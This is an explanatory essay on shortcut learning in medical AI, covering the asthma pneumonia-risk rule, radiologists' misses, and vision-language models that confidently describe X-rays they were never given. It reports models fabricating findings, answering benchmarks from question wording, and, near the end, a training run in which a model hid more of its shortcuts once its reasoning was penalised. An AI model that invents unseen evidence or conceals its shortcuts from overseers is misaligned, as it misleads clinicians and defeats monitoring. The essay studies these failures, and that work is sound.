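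The guideline can suggest different treatment for two patients who are both well enough to stay at home and both have pneumonia on an image and a positive test for a respiratory virus. If the patient is otherwise healthy, it suggests no antibiotics, and 14 of the 15 panel members who voted agreed. If the patient has other chronic illnesses, it suggests antibiotics in case there is also a bacterial infection, and 11 of 15 agreed. Experts evidently disagree about this even when they have the same evidence. According to *Community acquired pneumonia guidelines updates and disputes*, the Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to endorse the guideline because of a disagreement about antibiotics for some patients with a positive virus test.

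The film also plays a small part in judging how severe the illness is. *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* lists eleven criteria for severe pneumonia, including confusion, fast breathing and low blood pressure. Only one, shadows in more than one lobe of the lung, comes from an image. The guideline does not apply to patients with weakened immune systems, whose pneumonia differs in its causes and course, and it warns against applying its recommendations by rote.

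Doctors work through all this step by step for only some patients. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the leading theory of how they decide, which distinguishes automatic from deliberate thinking. Thinking is automatic when a radiologist recognises a pattern and has the diagnosis at once, and deliberate when the radiologist reasons through a film that doesn't match a familiar pattern. People switch between the two. Automatic recognition is the part of a radiologist's work most like a detector's, and the asthma case shows why deliberate thinking matters.

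### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, involving several institutions, that compared machine-learning methods for predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die. The hospital would admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and also safer for them, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) said that low-risk patients would have been given antibiotics and told to call if they didn't feel better.

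Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one of the project's datasets, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted risk factors. On another, their lead was only about 0.02.

The project also tried a method that produced rules people could read. It was less accurate than the networks, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. This is the opposite of what a doctor would expect, because asthma already makes it harder to breathe. But the rule was right about the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other patients. (Caruana and colleagues state this explanation as fact and give no figures for how many asthmatic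 patients went to intensive care.)

If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to admit, it would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept such patients alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew they could remove it by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, deleting asthma from the inputs, or relabeling all asthmatic patients as deaths. But they worried that the networks might have learned other such patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but as a single visible weight that anyone could change.

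Choosing logistic regression also put patients at risk. On the dataset where the networks led by 0.09, it would have ranked many more patients wrongly, and some of those errors could also have been deadly. Caruana and colleagues don't estimate how many. The choice still seems reasonable for a first clinical trial, because an ordinary test would have shown roughly how often logistic regression was wrong, whereas nobody could say which groups of patients the networks would endanger.

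### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

Some invented numbers show how the asthma rule could be both true and dangerous. Suppose 1,000 patients have both asthma and pneumonia.

| Care | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Home | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |

In the 1990s dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed, about 11% of all pneumonia patients died. A model trained on these invented patients would correctly learn that asthmatic patients have a below-average risk of 7%. That figure is an average over the kinds of care they received:

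P(death | asthma) = P(intensive care | asthma) × P(death | asthma, intensive care) + P(home | asthma) × P(death | asthma, home)

which here is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.07. The doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic patient needs a different number, the risk of death if this patient goes home. Statisticians who study cause and effect write it as P(death | asthma, do(home)). The "do" means that someone sets the care to "home", whatever the hospital would normally have chosen.

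The 7% depends on the hospital's admission habits, which the model was supposed to change. If the hospital sent all 1,000 patients home because of their low predicted risk, about 250 would die instead of 70. Even 250 is probably too low, because doctors presumably sent home the patients who looked least ill, so the death rate among the other 900 would likely be above 25%.

A high AUC doesn't rule out this problem. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so the asthma rule improves predictions for them, and removing it would, if anything, lower the score. Testing at another hospital wouldn't reveal the problem either if doctors there also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. The models had correctly learned that asthmatic patients were at lower risk given the treatment their doctors chose, though Caruana and colleagues write that models "incorrectly learn"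 that asthma lowers risk.

This problem affects a pneumonia detector somewhat less, because whether a patient has pneumonia today doesn't depend on what the doctor does tomorrow. It returns when a cue in the film, such as a chest drain, reflects care the patient has already received. It also returns if a hospital uses the score to decide who gets treatment, because the probability that a film has a certain label doesn't measure the patient's need for treatment.

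### A model that people can read

Twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of its datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a *generalised additive model*, which predicts the log odds of death as a sum:

log odds = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of facts

Each f is a curve that the computer learns from the data and that a person can plot and read. For example, the curve for age is −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. The difference of 0.62 means that the older patient's odds of dying are about 1.9 times as high, other things being equal. The model has 56 such terms.

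It was at least as accurate as the alternatives they tested on the same patients.

| Method | AUC for death from pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the readable model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. So on these data, hospitals could have used a model they could inspect without losing accuracy.

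The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, seek help sooner and get more aggressive treatment. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded blood urea, a measure of kidney function. Doctors tend not to order this test for patients who look healthy, so the model was using the doctor's impression of the patient as evidence.

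A person can repair a term like this by setting it to zero or redrawing its curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for doing so and uses it to give asthmatic patients an average risk. It calls the edit conservative because their risk should arguably be above average. The data can't show how far above if nearly all the asthmatic patients went to intensive care, so whoever edits the model has to rely on medical knowledge or guess.

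Editing has other limits. Caruana and colleagues warn that their model is still based on correlations, and that its curves would change if someone added or removed a fact and retrained it. If a hospital removed asthma and retrained, the model might partly identify the same patients by their wheezing, which is also among the 46 facts. Networks trained on X-rays also tend to switch to another cue when one is removed.

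The remedy is also hard to apply to images. It works because doctors understand what the column named "asthma" means. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, and a doctor would learn nothing from a curve showing how the risk changes with the brightness of one pixel.

### What a clinician can ask

Doctors were suspicious of the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew about asthma. They could ask why the pattern held, which the data couldn't explain because none of the 46 facts about each patient recorded whether they had gone to intensive care. Once doctors knew that asthmatics had been admitted to intensive care, they could work out what would happen if the hospital stopped admitting them. They could also recognise a patient who didn't fit the pattern, such as an asthmatic whose doctor planned to send them home.

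Training a pneumonia detector doesn't require any of this. The loss measures only how well p fits the label, so it doesn't reward a network for distinguishing patterns that would still hold if care changed from those that wouldn't, or for noticing that a film is unusual. A detector will give a probability of pneumonia even for an X-ray of a knee unless its developers add a separate check.

People don't always ask these questions. The doctors questioned the asthma rule because it was surprising and written down, and they might well have missed a harmful pattern that matched their expectations. A doctor who does ask why a pattern holds may also come up with a plausible explanation that is wrong. In the pneumonia model built by Caruana and colleagues, predicted risk jumps at around age 67 and again at around 86. The researchers think the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health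 insurance, and the second might reflect differences in how doctors treat the very old, or noise in the model. They present these explanations as guesses, and the data don't show which are correct.

Doctors could make the asthma error too. A hospital doctor who has seen nearly every asthmatic patient recover from pneumonia has seen the same outcomes that the model was trained on, and might easily conclude that asthma is nothing to worry about.

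### What radiologists miss

Experiments on radiologists give further reason not to idealise them. In a 2013 study, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules (small growths) in five CT scans. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, failing to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on another task.

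Radiologists miss real disease in the same way they missed the gorilla, which they could reasonably have been filtering out because it was dark and the nodules were bright. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which 50 radiologists searched chest CT scans for nodules. The final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes, and the more experienced radiologists reportedly did no better. In another study, researchers hid a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart on an ordinary chest X-ray. Only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees mentioned it, though they were not radiologists and the X-ray was one item in a longer case description.

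Radiologists' expectations have a large effect on what they find. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. In routine readings, radiologists missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who had been told which kind of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. All the patients had lesions, so this comparison doesn't show how many false alarms the instruction would have caused.

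The results are mixed. When 37 radiologists read abdominal scans after hearing that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney, they searched the named organ more thoroughly but found no more abnormalities in it than in the other organ. Overall, they found 44% of the abnormalities. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to detect incidental findings, which fall outside the immediate question, such as a possible cancer on a scan meant to check for pneumonia. They may also have search strategies for such findings.

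How common a disease is also affects clinicians' judgments. Hults and colleagues note that people tend to miss rare targets even when they know these may appear. This may be partly sensible, as it can be for a network to give lower scores to films from a hospital with little pneumonia. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, clinical history had a more modest effect, and radiologists also made poor use of an AI's predictions.

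Hults and colleagues caution that most of the 14 papers they reviewed don't establish that the missed object was unexpected, so some of the misses may be failures to divide attention between two known tasks. The cause matters for preventing errors, but much less for comparing clinicians with networks.

More important for that comparison, a radiologist who misses a breast mass overlooks a finding, while a network that uses a shortcut relies on something that isn't one. In both cases, the assigned task shaped what they responded to, since the radiologist was looking for nodules and the network was predicting a label.

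### The idealised human

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that critics of neural networks often judge them against an exaggerated view of human thought, a bias he calls *anthropofabulation* in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021). He borrows the idea from research on animals, where scientists have compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger behind Plexiglas, and attributed the difference in results to intelligence.

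Two of the criticisms Buckner answers apply to pneumonia detectors. One is that nobody can see why a network gave its answer. He replies that people can't reliably report their own reasons either. In experiments on *choice blindness*, participants choose one of several options, and the experimenter secretly hands them a different one. Most then explain why they chose the option they were handed, often without noticing the switch. A radiologist's account of why a film looked like pneumonia may also be partly made up afterwards.

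The other criticism is that networks exploit flaws in their objective instead of solving the intended problem. Buckner says people do this too. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned a few points. We blame the design of the game for this rather than concluding that the players are incapable of real learning, and Buckner thinks we should treat networks the same way. His argument fits the detector that recognised the hospital, since people chose its training films and objective.

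The psychologist Chaz Firestone makes a related point about how to test for differences. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows, its *competence*, from what it does in a particular test, its *performance*. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that things fall and merely lack the motor control to show it. (*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.)

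Firestone recommends giving people and machines the same limitations before comparing them, or adapting the task to each. For example, networks that have to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently label some patterns of noise as a crossword puzzle or a bagel. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. The detector that gives a probability of pneumonia for an image of a knee may be a similar case, since its only possible output is a probability of pneumonia. Its internal features might still distinguish knees from chests.

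In another of his examples, networks classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant because they relied on texture. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the object, and these networks used shape. They could have done so before, but their earlier training had not required it. Rebalancing had a similar effect on Müller and Berens's detector of fluid around the lungs.

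CheXNet and the four radiologists it was compared with all worked without the patient's history, older films or side views. This made the comparison a reasonable test of how well each reads a single film, but it left out most of how a doctor diagnoses pneumonia.

### What survives a fair comparison

These arguments remove some of the contrast between doctors and detectors. Doctors also rely on context and expectation, overlook things they aren't looking for, and can't always explain their conclusions. A criticism of detectors on these grounds alone applies to doctors too.

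Even if people share a network's weaknesses, the network may lack some of their strengths. Buckner explicitly leaves open whether networks can learn to tell causes from correlations. He notes that most aren't trained to do it, that some networks trained to do it have had success, and that many people also confuse the two. The asthma error concerns this ability, so his argument is no reason to dismiss it.

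Firestone's standard does narrow the difference between the doctors and the models. The doctors knew about the intensive care admissions, but the models' data lacked this information, so the comparison was hardly a fair test of reasoning. With a record of each patient's care, the models could have estimated the death rate among asthmatic patients treated at home. But there may have been very few of these patients, and they were probably less ill than the other asthmatic patients. Hospitals can't ethically send asthmatic patients home at random to find out. Someone would still have to recognise that the predicted risk didn't show whether a patient should be admitted, because training a model only to predict death doesn't teach it to make that distinction. This limitation comes from the training task and the data, and there is no proof that it applies to every neural network.

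A doctor who is unsure about a shadow can also look for more evidence by asking about the patient's heart, finding an older film or ordering a CT scan. A detector like CheXNet computes its probability from the one film it receives. Better training on the same films might make that probability more accurate, but would not give the detector a way to get more evidence. A hospital could build a larger system that requests further tests, but it would then be evaluating a different product.

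Radiologists who miss a breast mass still know what one looks like, so theirs is a failure of performance, which a colleague can correct by telling them to look again for a mass. The developers of the hip fracture detector at Mount Sinai could not have fixed it by telling it to ignore the scanner, because it could not take instructions and had apparently learned almost nothing about the bone that it could use instead. They would have had to retrain it. General AI models do accept instructions in words, so it is less clear that this difference applies to them.

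## General AI models that answer X-ray questions without the X-ray

People can give instructions to general AI models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, whereas they could not tell the hip fracture detector to ignore the scanner. These are vision-language models, like MedCLIP, but a doctor can show one an X-ray, ask about it in ordinary words and get an answer with an explanation. The same model can write complex software or solve a hard mathematical problem. Because it is not narrow in the way CheXNet is, one might expect it to avoid CheXNet's shortcuts.

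But the wording of a question can also be a shortcut, because it may give away the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that general models often describe X-rays they haven't been given, and that a small model with no access to images could beat radiologists on a chest X-ray test.

### Describing an image that isn't there

Stanford researchers compiled 200 questions about images, from chest X-rays to car number plates, and gave them to AI models without the images. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers also used GPT-5 to classify the replies, counting a reply as confident if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt.

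When asked to interpret a chest X-ray it had not been given, GPT-5 wrote a report in the standard format, describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a nonexistent brain scan. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues call this a *mirage*. They distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details while working on a real input. In a mirage, the input itself is imaginary, and the rest of the response depends on it.

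The wording of the request strongly affects how often models answer as if they had seen the missing image, an error called a mirage. When the researchers added a common instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, most models gave a mirage 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps reported the missing image more often than the same models did when a program called them directly, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question largely removed that difference. These prompts do assert something false, but a radiologist told that an X-ray was enclosed would still report that it was missing.

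Models asked about a missing image also tend to diagnose disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing image 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload failed inside a hospital's software, a doctor might receive an urgent diagnosis from a model like this instead of an error message.

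### How much of the score survives

Asadi and colleagues next ran four models on six standard tests of image understanding, three of them medical, with and without the images. They calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. On individual tests they kept between 60% and 99%, with the medical tests at the upper end.

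This ratio makes the problem look larger than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the medical tests, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% with the images could score 50% without them by guessing at random, which would keep two thirds of its accuracy. Lucky guesses matter less on the other two medical tests, which have up to five options per question.

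The paper reports some lower figures from a later experiment. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 32% of the questions in MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, without the images and 69% with them. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, it got 38% without the images and 78% with them. Without the images, it kept just under half its accuracy on each test. These results contradict the paper's statement that accuracy without images always exceeded what the images added, although the two experiments may have used separate runs.

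### A text-only model beats the radiologists

ReXVQA contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four American health systems. The questions cover, for example, whether a finding is present and where it is. The Stanford group trained Qwen2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot take images as input, on 100,000 of these questions and their answers. The frontier models it was compared with are far larger, some with hundreds of billions of parameters. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its earlier training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

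On held-out questions, the text-only model outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the official ones.

A question can give away its answer in several ways. Asking which lung contains the fluid reveals that there is fluid. Some wrong options are implausible, and some diseases are much more common than others, which makes the right answer easier to guess. Asadi and colleagues also suspect that the language models used to write test questions leave patterns that people don't notice.

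This is close to decisive evidence that a high score on ReXVQA does not require any ability to read an X-ray. Similarly, in the 2018 pneumonia study, a rule that used only the hospital's name could reach an AUC of 0.861.

The result is much weaker evidence about the general models. It doesn't show that the frontier models relied on the same cues as the text-only model. They can often answer without the images, but they may still use an image when they have one, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images. The text-only model's win also doesn't show that the radiologists read the films badly, because the model had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably had not.

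### Telling the model to guess

People who design such tests often remove the image and tell a model to guess, to find questions whose wording gives away the answer. The Stanford group compared this check with leaving out the image without mentioning it. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 and better in 5.

Asadi and colleagues think that a model told the image is missing reasons cautiously from the visible wording. If not told, they think, it answers as though the image existed, which lets it use associations it learned in training, including patterns peculiar to the test. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the test, which fits this account.

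They acknowledge that the explanation is an inference, since they did not look inside the models. A more mundane possibility is that the prompt interfered with the model's answers. The model was told in the system prompt to answer from the image, and then told in the added sentence that there was no image and that it should give reasons for its guess.

The usual check, removing questions that text-only models can solve, misses some questions that can be answered without images. MMMU-Pro applied this check, but GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of the four-option questions correctly without images, when random guessing would get 25%.

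### Cleaning the tests

The Stanford group's remedy, B-Clean, runs every model in a comparison without images and deletes any question that at least one of them answers correctly. The models then take the remaining questions with the images. The researchers did this for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Test | Questions kept | Accuracy without images, all questions | Accuracy with images, all questions | Accuracy with images, kept questions |
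|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 45% | 81% | 73% |
| MedXpertQA | 514 of 2,000 | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 32% | 69% | 23% |

B-Clean also deletes questions that a model guesses correctly by chance, so fewer than three quarters of the questions may have been faulty. Even if every question needed its image and the three models guessed at random among five options, at least one model would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would delete all of those.

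The kept questions are also unusually hard to answer from the wording alone, because all three models got them wrong without the images. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. Gemini 3 Pro's 73% on MMMU-Pro is therefore good evidence that it used the images there. Its 23% on MicroVQA is much weaker evidence, because guessing gets about 20%.

Cleaning changed the models' ranking only by swapping GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of the three tests, where their cleaned scores differed by at most two percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on all three tests before and after cleaning. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare models that took part in the cleaning.

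### Asking newer models to check the image

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, several of them newer than those in the Stanford study. It paired each of about 4,750 questions with four images: the right one, a wrong one of the same kind, a wrong one of a different kind, and a black rectangle. The paper gives the mirage rate as a share of all four, including the right image, so it cannot exceed 75%. The rates below are for four of the models, converted to a share of only the wrong and black images.

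| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to classify the image as well | With an added detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 99% | 81% | 8% |

The first column may overstate the models' failures. The judge checked only for signs of uncertainty, so it might have marked a confident, correct description of the wrong image as a failure.

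The drop to the second column is still large. Asking the three stronger models to state whether the image was relevant, unrelated or blank prevented most of their mirages. They could usually recognise a bad image but did not mention it unprompted, so their failure was largely one of performance in Firestone's sense. Gemma 3 apparently also lacked the competence to recognise bad images.

The added detector combines the model's own verdict with a score from a separate image network that measures how well the question matches the picture. On ReXVQA, this score could not distinguish the right patient's chest X-ray from another patient's (AUC 0.497). This is to be expected, since a question like "Is there fluid around the lungs?" makes sense for any chest X-ray. The detector could therefore miss an X-ray filed under the wrong name, which is one of the mistakes a hospital would most want to catch.

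### Why training allows it, and how to train against it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the loss. The limit on how much a single cue can lower a detector's loss applies equally to the whole image:

lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with the image = I(answer; image | question)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the wording of a yes-or-no question makes "no" 90% likely, a model that uses only the wording has an average loss of 0.33, and even a perfect reading of the image could lower the loss by only that much. If the wording gave no hint, the image could lower it by 0.69. Training therefore rewards a model less for using the image when the wording already predicts the answer well.

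Ordinary training data also pair every question with the right image, so the loss never penalises a model for answering when the image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues therefore added such cases. They first trained part of the model to match questions with the right images. Then they showed the model each question four times, once with the right image, once with a blank one and twice with wrong ones, and trained it to decline to answer unless the image was right.

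The experiment covered ten models, some more than once. The models gave mirages for 45% to 88% of the altered images before training and 3% to 18% afterwards. The rate also fell on MMStar, a test not used in the training, from 38% to 5%. Training on general examples of refusal did not have this effect, so the improvement seems to depend on training with the altered images.

However, the models also refuse some valid images. In four training runs of one model that differed only in their random numbers, the share of valid images refused ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A hospital could tolerate 3.5%, but probably not 25%. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

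### Detecting a mirage from inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a mirage in the internal activity of two open models while an image was present. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and genuine if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell the two kinds of answer apart on radiology questions with 72% to 75% accuracy. Its accuracy was about 96% when it could compare a mirage-like and a genuine answer to nearly the same question.

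A hospital would have only one answer to judge, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. The labels are also uncertain, since a model that gives the same answer with and without the X-ray may have ignored the image, or the image may have confirmed what the question's wording suggested.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the question's wording alone. In the other, it builds an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. Rewriting the test questions could prevent the first kind but perhaps not the second. They have not tested this hypothesis by altering the model's internal activity.

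Models may also answer when the X-ray is present but too poor to use. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) gave MedGemma, Google's medical model, images that they gradually blurred or covered with noise. They started with cases that the model had answered correctly and confidently, and tested each one with and without the option of replying that it didn't know. Eventually its rate of confident correct answers was no better than if it had given the same answer every time. At that point it still gave a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer, instead of declining, in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of image and damage. Its internal activity predicted whether it would answer or decline, with AUCs from 0.895 to 0.994. This prediction is of limited use to a doctor, who can already see whether the model has declined and needs to know whether it should have.

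### When the notes contradict the film

In practice, a model will often receive a patient's notes along with the X-ray. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The researchers then replaced either the X-ray or the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. They scored every answer against the original patient's diagnosis.

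| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Film and text from the same patient | 83% | 83% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| Film only | 67% | 68% |
| Original film, opposite text | 18% | 17% |
| Original text, opposite film | 82% | 82% |

With the text available, the X-ray made almost no difference. Swapping it for an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis lowered accuracy by one percentage point, while swapping the text reversed most of the answers.

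Following the text may be rational. The text was right 83% of the time and the models' reading of the X-ray 67%, so a program that had to choose between them should usually choose the text. The paper is unclear about what the text contained, describing it in one place as a report of the radiologist's findings and in another as the patient's history. If it included the findings, a human reader might well have trusted it too.

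It is still a serious problem for a doctor who wants an independent reading of the X-ray. If the notes are wrong, the model will tend to repeat the error and present it as a finding from the X-ray. Even if the notes are right, the doctor may count the same evidence twice, as with the hip fracture score.

The stronger models did much better with text that was merely irrelevant. When Restrepo and colleagues added five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. An older open model, LLaVA 1.5, fell from 79% to 66%.

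### How well current models read X-rays

The Stanford study's percentages describe the models of late 2025, all of which newer models have since replaced. General models have improved quickly on difficult radiology cases. In September 2025, CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released Radiology's Last Exam, a set of complex cases on which every major model initially scored below trainee radiologists. Two months later, the lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed 51% of the cases correctly, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

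The second version of the exam also asks models to rate their confidence and lets them answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models, including Claude Fable, on 200 cases. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model scored 758. So general models can do a substantial part of a specialist's work on hard cases, but radiologists are still clearly ahead. Many of the models gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because scores on the second also depend on confidence.

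Models built specifically for chest X-rays have continued to improve on ReXVQA, the test that the text-only model had topped. Microsoft Research's *Introducing CARE-X* (August 2026) reported 94% accuracy, six points above the next-best public model. It didn't report the model's score without the images, so we can't tell from the 94% alone how well CARE-X reads an X-ray.

CARE-X's performance on 1,047 chest X-rays from an Indian hospital group is a better guide. The task was to detect the same five conditions in every film, so the wording of the question couldn't reveal which patients were ill. CARE-X caught 89% of cases of free air in the abdomen and correctly cleared 94% of the other films. For collapsed lung, the figures were 83% and 75%. Each condition was present in 2.6% to 5.2% of the films, so at most about 15% of the films it flagged for collapsed lung would have shown one.

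Even with a fixed question, a model can use shortcuts in the image, such as the chest drains that may have influenced MedCLIP. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) found in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* that the features of several chest X-ray models contained information about which part of a collection a film came from. They had no hospital labels, so they used the collection's folders as a rough substitute. They did not test whether the models used this information for diagnosis.

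### Savant, jagged or strange?

General AI models don't fit the savant comparison, which implies one narrow, extraordinary skill. They can discuss an X-ray, write a program and translate a letter, and in radiology they still score below specialists.

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "savant systems" in a broader sense, for AI that far exceeds people at some tasks and falls well short at others. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) agree with her that AI will not simply climb a single scale from narrow to human to superhuman. But they note that many autistic people find the savant label deeply problematic. They prefer to call AI a *strange intelligence*, meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us.

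They conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than an optical illusion shows that people lack it. By the same reasoning, one excellent score doesn't show broad ability. So a model may describe a missing X-ray and still read real ones well, or get the top score on ReXVQA without being able to read X-rays at all.

Another common term for this pattern is "jagged intelligence", the title of an article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review. In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, and she argues that this isn't true of AI. This explains why comparing the models with doctors is misleading. Someone who can write a fluent radiology report has almost certainly learned to read X-rays, and would certainly notice if the X-ray were missing. The text-only model's convincing explanations show that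 neither inference is safe for a language model.

Some of Mitchell's examples of jaggedness are becoming dated. She cites an Apple study in which irrelevant details made models fail simple arithmetic problems, but the strongest models in Restrepo and colleagues' study largely ignored irrelevant reports. Her advice on testing is less dated. Psychologists who study babies and animals spend years designing controls to detect right answers reached for the wrong reasons, and she wants AI researchers to do the same. Removing the image is one such control.

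"Jagged" and "strange" describe these models better than "savant", but neither word explains what causes the gaps. The training objective partly explains mirages.

### General models and the training score

After learning from text and images, many general models go through *reinforcement learning*, in which they produce answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues (*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, 2026) used 400 questions from four medical tests to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning on medical images. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

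| | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.5% | 34.5% |
| After training on questions with images | 58.8% | 54.8% |
| After training on text-only questions | 56.3% | 47.0% |

Training on images slightly improved the model's answers when it was given the image, but the gain was not statistically significant. It greatly improved the model's answers without the image, so the advantage of having the image shrank from 22 percentage points to 4.

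Part of this may be because the trained model declines to answer less often. The original model did worse with no image (34.5%) than with a blank grey one (43.5%), perhaps because it sometimes declined. If so, training taught it to stop declining, as expected when a refusal is never rewarded and a guess sometimes is.

Zafar and colleagues then added a reward for changing the answer when they replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. Accuracy with the image rose to 63.3%. But when they scrambled the image, the new model kept the same answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original, so it probably had not learned to rely more on the image. Some of the test questions also came from collections used in its training.

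A reward can also change what a model reveals about its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

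## What hospitals should test before and after deployment

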